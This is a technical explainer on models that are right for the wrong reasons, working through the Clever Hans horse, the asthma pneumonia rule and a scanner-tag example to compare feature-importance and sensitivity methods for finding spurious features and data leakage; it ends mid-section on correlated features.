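# Using feature importance and sensitivity tests to find models that are right for the wrong reasons

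## How an accurate model can rely on the wrong feature

A machine-learning model is right for the wrong reasons when its correct predictions depend on something with no lasting connection to the task. For example, a classifier meant to detect disease in X-rays may instead recognise which hospital took the picture, and it will still score well on any test that uses pictures from the same hospitals. Researchers also call this shortcut learning or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904. Data scientists use two main kinds of check to look for it before they deploy a model. Feature importance measures how much an input matters to the model, and is usually called attribution when it concerns a single prediction. A sensitivity test deliberately changes an input and measures how the output changes.

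### The horse Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who believed he had taught the horse to calculate, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission, and a commission that examined the performances in September 1904 found no trickery. It had looked for the signals that animal trainers traditionally use and found none.

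In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described testing whether the horse Hans could answer correctly when nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 when nobody did. Pfungst found the same pattern with addition. Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Hans gave 3 correct answers in 31 attempts when neither man knew the sum, and 29 in 31 after they had told each other their numbers.

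Pfungst then looked for what the horse needed from the questioner. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The cue was a head movement. People bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and when the taps reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up by a tiny amount. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk. Pfungst reported that anyone who made these movements on purpose could get Hans to give any answer they liked.

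Earlier attempts with blinders had misled several observers. The first pair von Osten agreed to was too small and stood out from the head, so in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right. An observer who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual sign.

Before Pfungst, almost every demonstration of the horse's talent had a questioner who knew the answer and whom the horse could see. Another hundred such demonstrations would have increased the public's confidence without showing whether the horse could do arithmetic. The usual way of testing a machine-learning model has the same weakness.

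### Training, features and held-out accuracy

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. Each input to the function is a feature, such as a column in a table, a pixel or region of an image, or a word in a text. The label is what the model has to predict, such as a diagnosis. Some patterns inside an image, a recording or a text, such as a printed tag or a blurred background, act as features without having a column of their own. These patterns are called cues. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the others fixed, changes the model's output.

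During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit examples with known labels. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions perfectly fit any fixed set of training examples. Developers have only limited control over which of these functions the algorithm finds.

To test whether a model works on new cases, developers set aside part of the data before training, usually at random, and later measure the share of those cases that the model predicts correctly. This share, called held-out accuracy, is very good at revealing a common failure called overfitting. For example, a model that has memorised the record numbers of the sick patients in the training set cannot use them to identify new sick patients, so its held-out accuracy will be far below its accuracy on the training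 data.

Testing on held-out data doesn't expose a misleading feature that predicts the label equally well in the training and held-out data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Adding more pictures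 of the same kind would not have distinguished these rules, because all three give the right answer on every such picture.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real-world case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appears on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, this was enough for a fairly good guess at the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the problem starts before the final test. Developers also use held-out data to choose among candidate models, and if those data contain the same misleading pattern, the selection won't weed out models that rely on it.

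### A worked example: the scanner tag

A numerical example with two features shows the problem. A hospital trains a model to diagnose a disease, using data in which half of the patients have it. The model receives a clinical sign, *c*, and a tag that the scanner prints on the image, *t*. Each is either +1 (pointing to disease) or −1 (pointing to health). The sign agrees with the true diagnosis in 80% of patients and the tag in 90%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two are independent, so knowing the sign doesn't help predict the tag.

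The best possible model for these data follows from Bayes' rule. Before looking at anything, the odds of disease are 1 to 1. A sign of +1 is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4, and a sign of −1 divides them by 4. The tag multiplies or divides them by 9 (0.9 against 0.1). Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

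log-odds of disease = 1.386*c* + 2.197*t*

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half; positive values favour disease and negative values favour health. Because 2.197 is larger than 1.386, the tag *t* alone determines whether the sum is positive or negative, and the sign can change only the predicted probability. If tag and sign both point to disease, the odds of disease are 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If the tag points to disease and the sign to health, the odds are 9 to 4, about 69%, and the model still predicts disease.

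Suppose a second hospital uses the same model, but the tag there is unrelated to the diagnosis and is right half the time. For every 1,000 patients, the cases divide as follows.

| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and tag both agree with the diagnosis | 720 | 400 |
| Only the tag agrees | 180 | 100 |
| Only the sign agrees | 80 | 400 |
| Neither agrees | 20 | 100 |
| Correct decisions of the full model, which follows the tag | 900 | 500 |
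| Correct decisions of a model that uses the sign alone | 800 | 800 |

The full model is 90% accurate at the training hospital but 50% accurate at the second, no better than chance. A model that uses only the sign is 80% accurate at both.

At the training hospital, no rule using these two features can beat the full model's 90% accuracy, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. At the second hospital, its probabilities are badly off. When the tag and sign agree, the model assigns its decision a 97% chance of being correct, but the true figure is 80%. When they disagree, the figures are 69% and 20%.

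Held-out data from the training hospital would not reveal that the model relies on the tag. A larger held-out set would only make the 90% estimate more precise. A developer who compares the two models on held-out accuracy will choose the one that follows the tag, because it scores ten percentage points higher. Data from the second hospital would reveal the problem, but developers often do not have such data, and data from a second hospital that used its scanners in the same way would not help. This is why developers examine how the model uses its inputs.

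### Spurious features, confounding, leakage, proxies and context

The scanner tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the available data but has no connection to the task that we can expect to hold when the model is used. Writers often confuse several related terms, some for how spurious features arise and others for things that resemble them.

In statistics, "spurious" has a narrower meaning. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines a spurious correlation as one that is coincidental or that arises from confounding, where an outside variable influences both of the things observed. Suppose the hospital's data come from two clinics. One is a chest clinic full of sick people, and its scanner prints the +1 tag. The other screens mostly healthy people, and its scanner prints −1. The clinic then determines both the tag and the chance of disease, so the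 two stay correlated as long as each clinic keeps the same scanner and the same mix of patients.

The same tag could also predict disease because staff send patients to a particular scanner after a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, and the training images come from that later visit. This is leakage, which means that the training or evaluation data contain information that will not be available when someone uses the model. A new patient has not yet been diagnosed, so the tag cannot reflect a diagnosis. Confounding would produce the same data, but a model that relied on a confounded tag would keep working at the training hospital and fail elsewhere. With leakage, the model fails at the training hospital too, as soon as staff start using it.

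A proxy is a feature that carries much of the same information as another. If the two scanners also save their images at different resolutions, the resolution is a proxy for the tag. If a developer then crops the tag out of every image, the model may do as well as before, and for the same bad reason. Some proxies are legitimate, such as the temperature a doctor takes to check for infection.

Legitimate context is harder to separate from the rest, because it can also predict the label without a causal link. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. The problem with the scanner tag is therefore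 that its link with the disease may not last.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, also allows for some use of context, since people rely on it too. It treats a spurious feature as harmful when that feature alone is enough to trigger a class whose object is absent from the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The scanner tag is harmful by this standard, because the model diagnoses disease in a healthy patient without the clinical sign whenever the tag reads +1. The standard is more useful for pictures of objects, where anyone can see whether the object is present, than for a table of medical records, where every column is context of some kind.

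### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

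Researchers on the project also tried a method that produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, though the rule would seem absurd to a doctor. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average, but a hospital relying on a model that labelled them as low-risk might have sent them home.

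The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they kept the networks out of the planned trial. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing the feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other misleading patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, pregnancy too would appear to lower the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could read and change.

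Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and sums the results, along with a few terms for pairs of features. As in the two-term formula of the scanner example, each term contributes an amount of log-odds that a reader can inspect separately. They trained the model on 9,847 patients, described by 46 features, and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the methods they compared. Yet it had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and apparently also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

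The asthma feature does not fit most of the categories above. It is closest to a proxy, because it stands in for whether the patient went to intensive care, which the table does not record. Its link to survival is neither a coincidence nor confounding in the usual sense, since asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. A definition of "spurious" as "non-causal" would therefore exclude it. It is not ordinary leakage either, because doctors know about a patient's asthma before they decide on admission.

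Testing the model at another hospital would probably not have exposed the problem, as long as doctors there also treated asthmatics with special urgency. The pattern stops holding only when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. If it doesn't admit patients with low predicted risk, asthmatics lose the treatment that made their risk low.

### Spurious for what use?

The same asthma pattern can be right for another user. In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but adds that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen to that patient without that care. The asthma feature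 is therefore spurious for the doctor but not for the insurer, even though the data, the model and the held-out accuracy are the same.

No calculation on the data alone can therefore identify a spurious feature. If the names in the scanner example were exchanged, so that *t* was a good blood test and *c* was the tag, the formula, the table of training cases and any importance score computed from them would be identical. But the model that follows *t* would then be the right one to use, and a reviewer who removed *t* would do harm. To tell which feature is spurious, the reviewer has to know what a scanner tag is and how hospitals use scanners.

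*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as an input that encodes the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the task's data. It leaves domain experts to judge whether a given signal fits that definition. The judgement is easy in the paper's own example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, because the tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. But "no meaningful connection" is the wrong test for the asthma feature, whose connection is meaningful and medically well understood. The problem with that feature is what the hospital would do with the prediction.

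Researchers also disagree on what the expert should be judging. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded each paper's objections to them. They found that 126 papers objected that the correlation fails to hold in new data, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does harm, and 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could raise several objections). Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. All four objections apply to the scanner tag, which is why such cases make good illustrations. Only the last two apply to asthma. The correlation holds in new data from similar hospitals and asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, but relying on it would do harm, and no doctor would use it in the direction that the model does.

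Experts can also be unsure why a feature appears to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that lung disease and chest pain did so because patients with them received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before editing those terms. Another curve showed a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This is probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing value reflects a doctor's impression of the patient. That impression might be legitimate information for a model used after the doctor's examination, but a poor basis for one meant to replace the examination.

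### Four premises behind the checks

Anyone who approves a model based on importance scores or sensitivity tests makes four assumptions, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. The check reports what the model relies on. A high score should mean that the output would change if the feature changed, and a low score that it would not. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods could signal dependence on a spurious cue in models that did not depend on it.

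2. The spurious feature is among the things inspected. A table with a column for the scanner tag makes this easy. In an image the tag is a patch of pixels that somebody has to notice, and a faint blur may escape everyone. The commission of 1904 examined Hans for a trainer's signals and did not find the involuntary jerk of the head.

3. A person can recognise the feature as illegitimate. The asthma rule gave itself away because it contradicted what every doctor knows. Had intensive care merely brought the asthmatics' risk down to slightly above average, the model would have shown a small increase in risk for asthma, and a reader might well have found it plausible.

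4. Removing the feature improves the model where people will use it. In the scanner example, dropping the tag costs ten percentage points of accuracy at the training hospital and gains thirty at the second, so the answer depends on where the model is going. In the pneumonia model, deleting the asthma term stops the model from counting asthma as a protection, but it then treats asthmatics like other patients, when without hospital care their risk is much higher. Caruana and colleagues therefore mention another repair, in which an expert redraws the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

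## Feature-importance scores and what each one measures

Data scientists use the term "feature importance" for several different quantities. The scanner tag in the worked example has three importance scores, all of them correct. Making the tag useless to the finished model lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, while training a model without the tag lowers it by 10 points. The third score, 2.197 units of log-odds, is the tag's contribution to one patient's prediction.

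*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) distinguishes a feature's importance in a population from its importance to a model. Population importance concerns the process that produced the data, and the model is only a tool for studying that process. Importance to a model is how much that particular model relies on the feature. A search for spurious features concerns importance to the model, because a tag can carry a lot of information about the diagnosis without the model using it.

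### Shuffling a feature

To compute permutation importance, a data scientist uses a trained model and a set of labelled cases, preferably ones held out of training. The data scientist measures the model's average loss, which rises as predictions get worse, then shuffles the values in one column among the cases and measures the loss again, keeping the model and the other columns the same.

permutation importance of a feature = average loss with its column shuffled − average loss with the data intact

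After the shuffle, the column contains the same values as before, but they have no connection with the label or with the other features.

In the scanner example, the loss is the share of wrong decisions. Shuffling *t* gives each patient the tag of a randomly chosen patient, which is right half the time. The model follows the tag, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the tag's importance is 40 percentage points. Shuffling *c* leaves the loss unchanged, because the sign never changes a decision.

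Shuffling the tags divides the training hospital's patients into the same four groups, in the same proportions, as the second hospital's patients. Permutation importance therefore predicts the model's failure at the second hospital without any data from there. The prediction is right only if the tag is the only difference between the hospitals, which nobody can check from the training data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling does not change the loss. The tag's ratio is 5, since the error rate rises from 10% to 50%, and the sign's is 1. To remove the chance in a single shuffle, they combine each case's value for the feature with the rest of every other case and average over all the pairs.

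A feature can have a high score even if it has no correlation with the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are independent coin flips and the label is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but a model that uses both is always right, and shuffling either one reduces its accuracy to 50%. A developer who screened features by their correlation with the label would miss both.

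### Retraining without a feature

To measure drop-column importance, a data scientist deletes a column, retrains on the remaining columns with the same algorithm, and compares the new model with the original. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

drop-column importance of a feature = average loss of the model retrained without it − average loss of the original model

A model retrained without *t* follows the clinical sign and is right for 80% of patients, down from 90%, so the tag's importance is 10 points. A model retrained without *c* follows the tag and is still right for 90%, so the sign's importance is zero.

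The tag scores 10 here and 40 under shuffling because the retrained model can use the sign instead, while the original model keeps following the scrambled tag. Researchers disagree about what the lower score measures. *LOCO-AdaMP* describes it as the feature's importance to the specific trained model. Fisher and colleagues call it algorithm reliance and argue that comparing two models cannot measure how much either relies on a feature. The scanner example supports them. If the sign agreed with the diagnosis in 89% of patients instead of 80%, the tag's drop-column importance would fall to 1 point, even though the original model would still follow the tag for every patient.

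The training hospital can still use the score for another decision, since it measures what the hospital would lose without the tag. The score can also be close to zero for a feature that the model uses heavily, if another column contains the same information.

On real data, the two methods can rank features differently for the same model. Ewald and colleagues show this for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days.

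Retraining gives one alternative model, but there may be many. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the range of model reliance across all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If the developers in the scanner example accept a loss of up to ten points, reliance on the tag ranges from 1, for the model that uses only the sign, to 5. The minimum of 1 means that at least one acceptable model doesn't rely on the tag. A high minimum would mean that every acceptable model relies on it.

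### Why accuracy hides the clinical sign

Shuffling and retraining both gave the sign a score of zero, although the model uses it. Among patients whose tag points to disease, the predicted probability is 69% or 97%, depending on the sign. A change in predicted probability affects accuracy only if it crosses 50%.

Log-loss does reflect such changes. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, averaged over patients. A sick patient contributes 0.027 if the predicted probability of disease is 97%, 0.368 if it is 69%, and 3.611 if it is 3%.

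| | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, data intact | 90% | 0.252 |
| Original model, *c* shuffled | 90% | 0.417 |
| Original model, *t* shuffled | 50% | 0.880 |
| Model retrained without *c* | 90% | 0.325 |
| Model retrained without *t* | 80% | 0.500 |

Measured in log-loss, the sign has a permutation importance of 0.165 and a drop-column importance of 0.073, while the tag has 0.628 and 0.248. Shuffling the tag makes the original model perform worse than one that gives every patient a probability of 50%, which would have a log-loss of 0.693. This happens because the original model still makes confident predictions based on the tag, even though shuffling has made the tag meaningless.

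The choice of loss matters most when the spurious feature is the weaker one. Suppose *t* is a good blood test and *c* is the scanner tag. Both methods would give the tag a score of zero if the loss were based on accuracy, and a reviewer might conclude that the model ignored it. But if the hospital then treated everyone with a predicted risk above 80%, the tag would determine which patients with a positive blood test were treated.

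Ewald and colleagues prove a more general result about log-loss. If the original and retrained models are both the best possible, a drop-column score of zero means that the feature adds no information about the label to what the other features provide. This does not hold for squared error, because a model can predict the average outcome perfectly while ignoring a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes.

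### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they are a way of sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. With *p* features, the value of feature *j* is

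φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include *j*, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *j*.

A model needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires filling in the hidden features. One way is to draw each hidden feature separately from its own distribution and average the predictions. In the scanner example, the sign and the tag each average zero. For a patient with *c* = *t* = +1, the log-odds of disease are 0 when both features are hidden, 1.386 with the sign alone, 2.197 with the tag alone, and 3.583 with both. The sign adds 1.386 and the tag adds 2.197 whichever is revealed first, so these are their Shapley values.

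The values always add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically the model's average output or its output for a baseline such as an empty text.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must have a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination of features.

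This proof doesn't settle how to fill in the hidden features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) defines v(S) as the expected prediction given the revealed features. A positive sign then counts partly as evidence of a positive tag, and the same patient's values become 1.581 for the sign and 2.003 for the tag. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, report that researchers call this version "true to the data" and the version with separate distributions "true to the model". The separate distributions work better for finding spurious features, because a feature the model ignores always gets zero.

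To score features across a whole dataset, data scientists often average the absolute Shapley values over all cases, which again gives 1.386 and 2.197 in the scanner example. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents SAGE, a method that instead divides the model's overall performance among the features. Data scientists can apply the same idea to accuracy by measuring, for each set of features, the accuracy of the best model that uses only that set. The full model is 40 points more accurate than a coin flip. The sign adds 30 points if it is added first and none if it is added after the tag, so it gets the average, 15 points, and the tag gets the other 25.

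Shapley values can take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes one billion at 30 features. Most software therefore estimates them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that they are much more complicated than LOCO and have little to offer beyond it. That argument is about importance in a population, though. LOCO compares the average loss of two models, so a doctor can't use it to learn why the model gave one patient a high risk.

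### LIME's local linear fit

LIME also explains one prediction at a time, by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the case by parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME then makes many altered copies with random parts removed, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear function to the outputs. The fit minimises

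Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

where f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy, g(z′) is the linear function's output given the list of parts still present, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. A limit on the number of parts in the linear function keeps the explanation short.

For the patient with *c* = *t* = +1, "removing" a feature here means switching it to −1. The disease probability is 97.3% with neither feature switched, 69.2% with only the sign switched, 30.8% with only the tag switched, and 2.7% with both switched. A linear function fits these probabilities exactly, with a weight of 0.281 for the sign and 0.665 for the tag, so switching the sign lowers the probability by 28 percentage points and switching the tag lowers it by 67.

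Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one prediction, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

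LIME can only show that a model relies on parts of the input that LIME can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so an explanation in terms of patches cannot show that the model relies on it. Such an explanation would also miss a model's reliance on a blur or a difference in brightness across a whole X-ray.

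### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

Removing parts repeatedly is slow for a large neural network. It is much faster to compute the network's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. For the scanner model's log-odds, the gradient is 1.386 for the sign and 2.197 for the tag for every patient.

The gradient of the predicted probability depends on the patient. When both features point to disease, the probability is 97% and the tag's gradient is 0.058. When the sign points to health instead, the probability is 69% and the tag's gradient is 0.468, eight times as large, although the tag's weight is the same. Close to 0% or 100%, a small change in any input barely changes the probability, so even a decisive feature can have a tiny gradient.

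Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients between a baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks. With x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the attribution to feature *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. With a baseline of *c* = *t* = 0, the patient's log-odds again divide into 1.386 for the sign and 2.197 for the tag.

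The division is less clear-cut for probabilities, because it depends on the path. The probability rises by 0.473 between the baseline and the patient, and the straight line assigns 0.183 of this to the sign and 0.290 to the tag. Changing the sign first and then the tag would assign 0.300 to the sign and 0.173 to the tag, reversing their ranking. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy the same formal conditions as the straight line, except possibly symmetry between features.

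The baseline can also hide a cue. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero however the model uses it. With a black baseline, a solid black tag on an X-ray would not appear in the heatmap.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the network's output. It starts with the output score as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. In its basic form, the relevance of unit *i* is

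Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the unit's activation and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit *j* in the next layer. Each unit thus receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. The scanner model has a single layer, so one step divides the score of 3.583 into 1.386 and 2.197. In deeper networks the result depends on the internal connections, and two networks that compute the same function can get different heatmaps. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function. Researchers usually read these heatmaps one by one, though some cluster large numbers of them to look for unknown cues.

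### Importance scores built into tree models

Decision-tree software often provides a score called impurity-based importance, which needs no extra computation. During training, the algorithm splits the cases into groups whose labels are less mixed. A feature's score is the total reduction in mixing from its splits.

This score is biased towards features with many different values. Among 1,000 patients, the scanner tag allows only one split, but a unique record number allows 999, and some of those will separate the training labels by chance. A meaningless record number can therefore look important. Permutation importance on held-out patients is a good check, because splits that worked by chance in training will not help there, so shuffling the record number will barely reduce performance. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* reports that the older scores for tree models can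 fall for a feature when the model is changed to rely on it more.

### What high and low scores leave open

A high score from a suitable method is evidence that the model relies on a feature, but it doesn't show whether the model should. A good blood test would get the same score if it took the tag's place. Ribeiro and colleagues could reject "Posting" because they knew it was part of a message header and had nothing to do with religion.

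Permutation and drop-column importance also measure the size of an effect but not its direction, which a reviewer would need to make this judgement. In the pneumonia model, doctors recognised the problem because asthma lowered the predicted risk. A permutation score could have been equally high if asthma had raised it. The Shapley value for an individual patient would show the direction, but averaging absolute values over a dataset removes it.

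A low score can also mislead. If a reviewer calculates permutation importance with labelled patients from the second hospital, the tag's importance is zero, although the model still follows the tag in every decision. The tag there is already unrelated to the diagnosis and to the sign, so shuffling it doesn't change accuracy or log-loss on average. The tag's average absolute Shapley value, in log-odds, is 2.197 at both hospitals.

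Kapar and colleagues distinguish loss-based methods such as permutation importance from prediction-based methods such as SHAP. A loss-based score measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, so it can miss a feature that the model uses but that doesn't improve its predictions. A prediction-based score measures the feature's effect on the model's output and doesn't need labels. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model relies on the tag at a new hospital should therefore use a prediction-based score.

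### Finding leakage in tables

On tabular data, the case for importance scores is strongest for detecting leakage. Suppose the hospital's data also contain a treatment code that staff enter after the diagnosis and that matches the diagnosis in 99% of patients. In the best model for these data, the code has a weight of 4.595, more than the sign and tag combined, so it determines every prediction. Shuffling the code lowers accuracy by 49 points, while shuffling either of the other features doesn't change it. Because the column has a name, a reviewer can ask the staff when they fill it in.

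Ribeiro and colleagues make this argument about an earlier case in which patient IDs were strongly correlated with the label. They expected the problem to be very hard to find from the raw data and predictions, but much easier if an explanation listed the patient ID as a reason, though they did not test this. The blog post *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* also recommends looking for suspiciously important features as a sign of leakage.

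The post's own example is a different kind of data error. Its author was predicting river flow at 26 sites and found that the error rose sharply for the forecasts with the latest issue date, when it should have been lowest. The author computed permutation importance on those forecasts alone and got zero for every weather feature, which led to the discovery of missing values introduced by mistake. The SAGE paper also used importance to identify features that researchers had deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing the units of a duration. These cases show that importance scores can help find a faulty column, but neither directly tests whether the scores can detect leakage.

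*AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) describes a case of actual leakage. Its dataset combines sensor readings with a simulated water network. In the first version, a rule with fixed thresholds calculated the water-quality label from eight columns, all of which were also inputs to the models. Another 20 inputs were altered copies of four of these columns. A random forest classified more than 99% of held-out cases correctly, essentially by reconstructing the rule. The paper reports that SHAP put 99.7% of the total importance on the label-defining columns and their copies, and presents this as evidence that explanations can be used to audit a dataset.

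The 99.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. All 28 inputs were columns that define the label or copies of them, so any method would have put all of the importance there. Four sensor columns and their copies received the 99.7%, and the other four label-defining columns received the remaining 0.3%. A fair test would have included columns that neither defined the label nor copied those that did, so that SHAP could have assigned importance to them instead.

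SHAP's one useful clue was that the model depended mostly on the air. Air temperature and its copies had 50% of the importance, and the three measurements of the surrounding air had about 67% between them. That is odd for a water-quality model, and someone who didn't know the labelling rule would have had a reason to ask about it.

### Leakage without a suspicious column

When leakage comes from the rows of a table, there may be no suspicious column to find. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, using three types of model and five random splits of each dataset. In one experiment, Sharma copied 20% of the test cases, with their labels, into the training data, which raised the test AUC by an average of 1.52 percentage points. The increase was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.65 for logistic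 regression.

Sharma did not calculate importance scores, but they would be of little help because the duplicated rows add no new column, and a model that memorises them does so through combinations of ordinary features. In the hospital's table, the scores might show the model relying on age, blood pressure and the clinical sign, which are the features a doctor would want it to use.

Other leaks in the benchmark do pass through a column. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the cases in it. Sharma added a column of random categories and calculated these averages before separating the test data, so test labels influenced the column. The AUC rose by 2.42 points on average. For logistic regression, it rose by 5.87 points with about two cases per category but only 0.61 with fifty, because each test label has less influence on a larger average. An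 importance score might well expose this leak, since random categories should not matter.

Leakage through time can also leave the columns looking normal. Neji and colleagues trained a random forest on the real sensor readings in the current version of their data, using the eight columns that define the old label. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight, was 0.976 when they split the readings at random and 0.341 when they trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones. The sensors usually record every second or two, so a random split places near-copies of most test readings in the training data. Both tests used the same eight columns, and splitting the data by time exposed the problem. Checking for duplicated rows similarly means comparing the training and test cases directly.

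## Importance scores when features are correlated

When columns are correlated, a model can rely on a spurious column that still gets a low importance score, because another column carries the same information. Correlation can also cause the opposite error, where a column that the model never uses gets a nonzero score.

### A duplicated scanner tag

Suppose two computer systems at the training hospital each export the scanner tag, so the table contains it twice, as *t₁* and *t₂*. The copies agree for every patient. Any two weights that add up to 2.197 give the same predictions as before. Many training algorithms penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours an equal split:

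log-odds of disease = 1.386*c* + 1.099*t₁* + 1.099*t₂*

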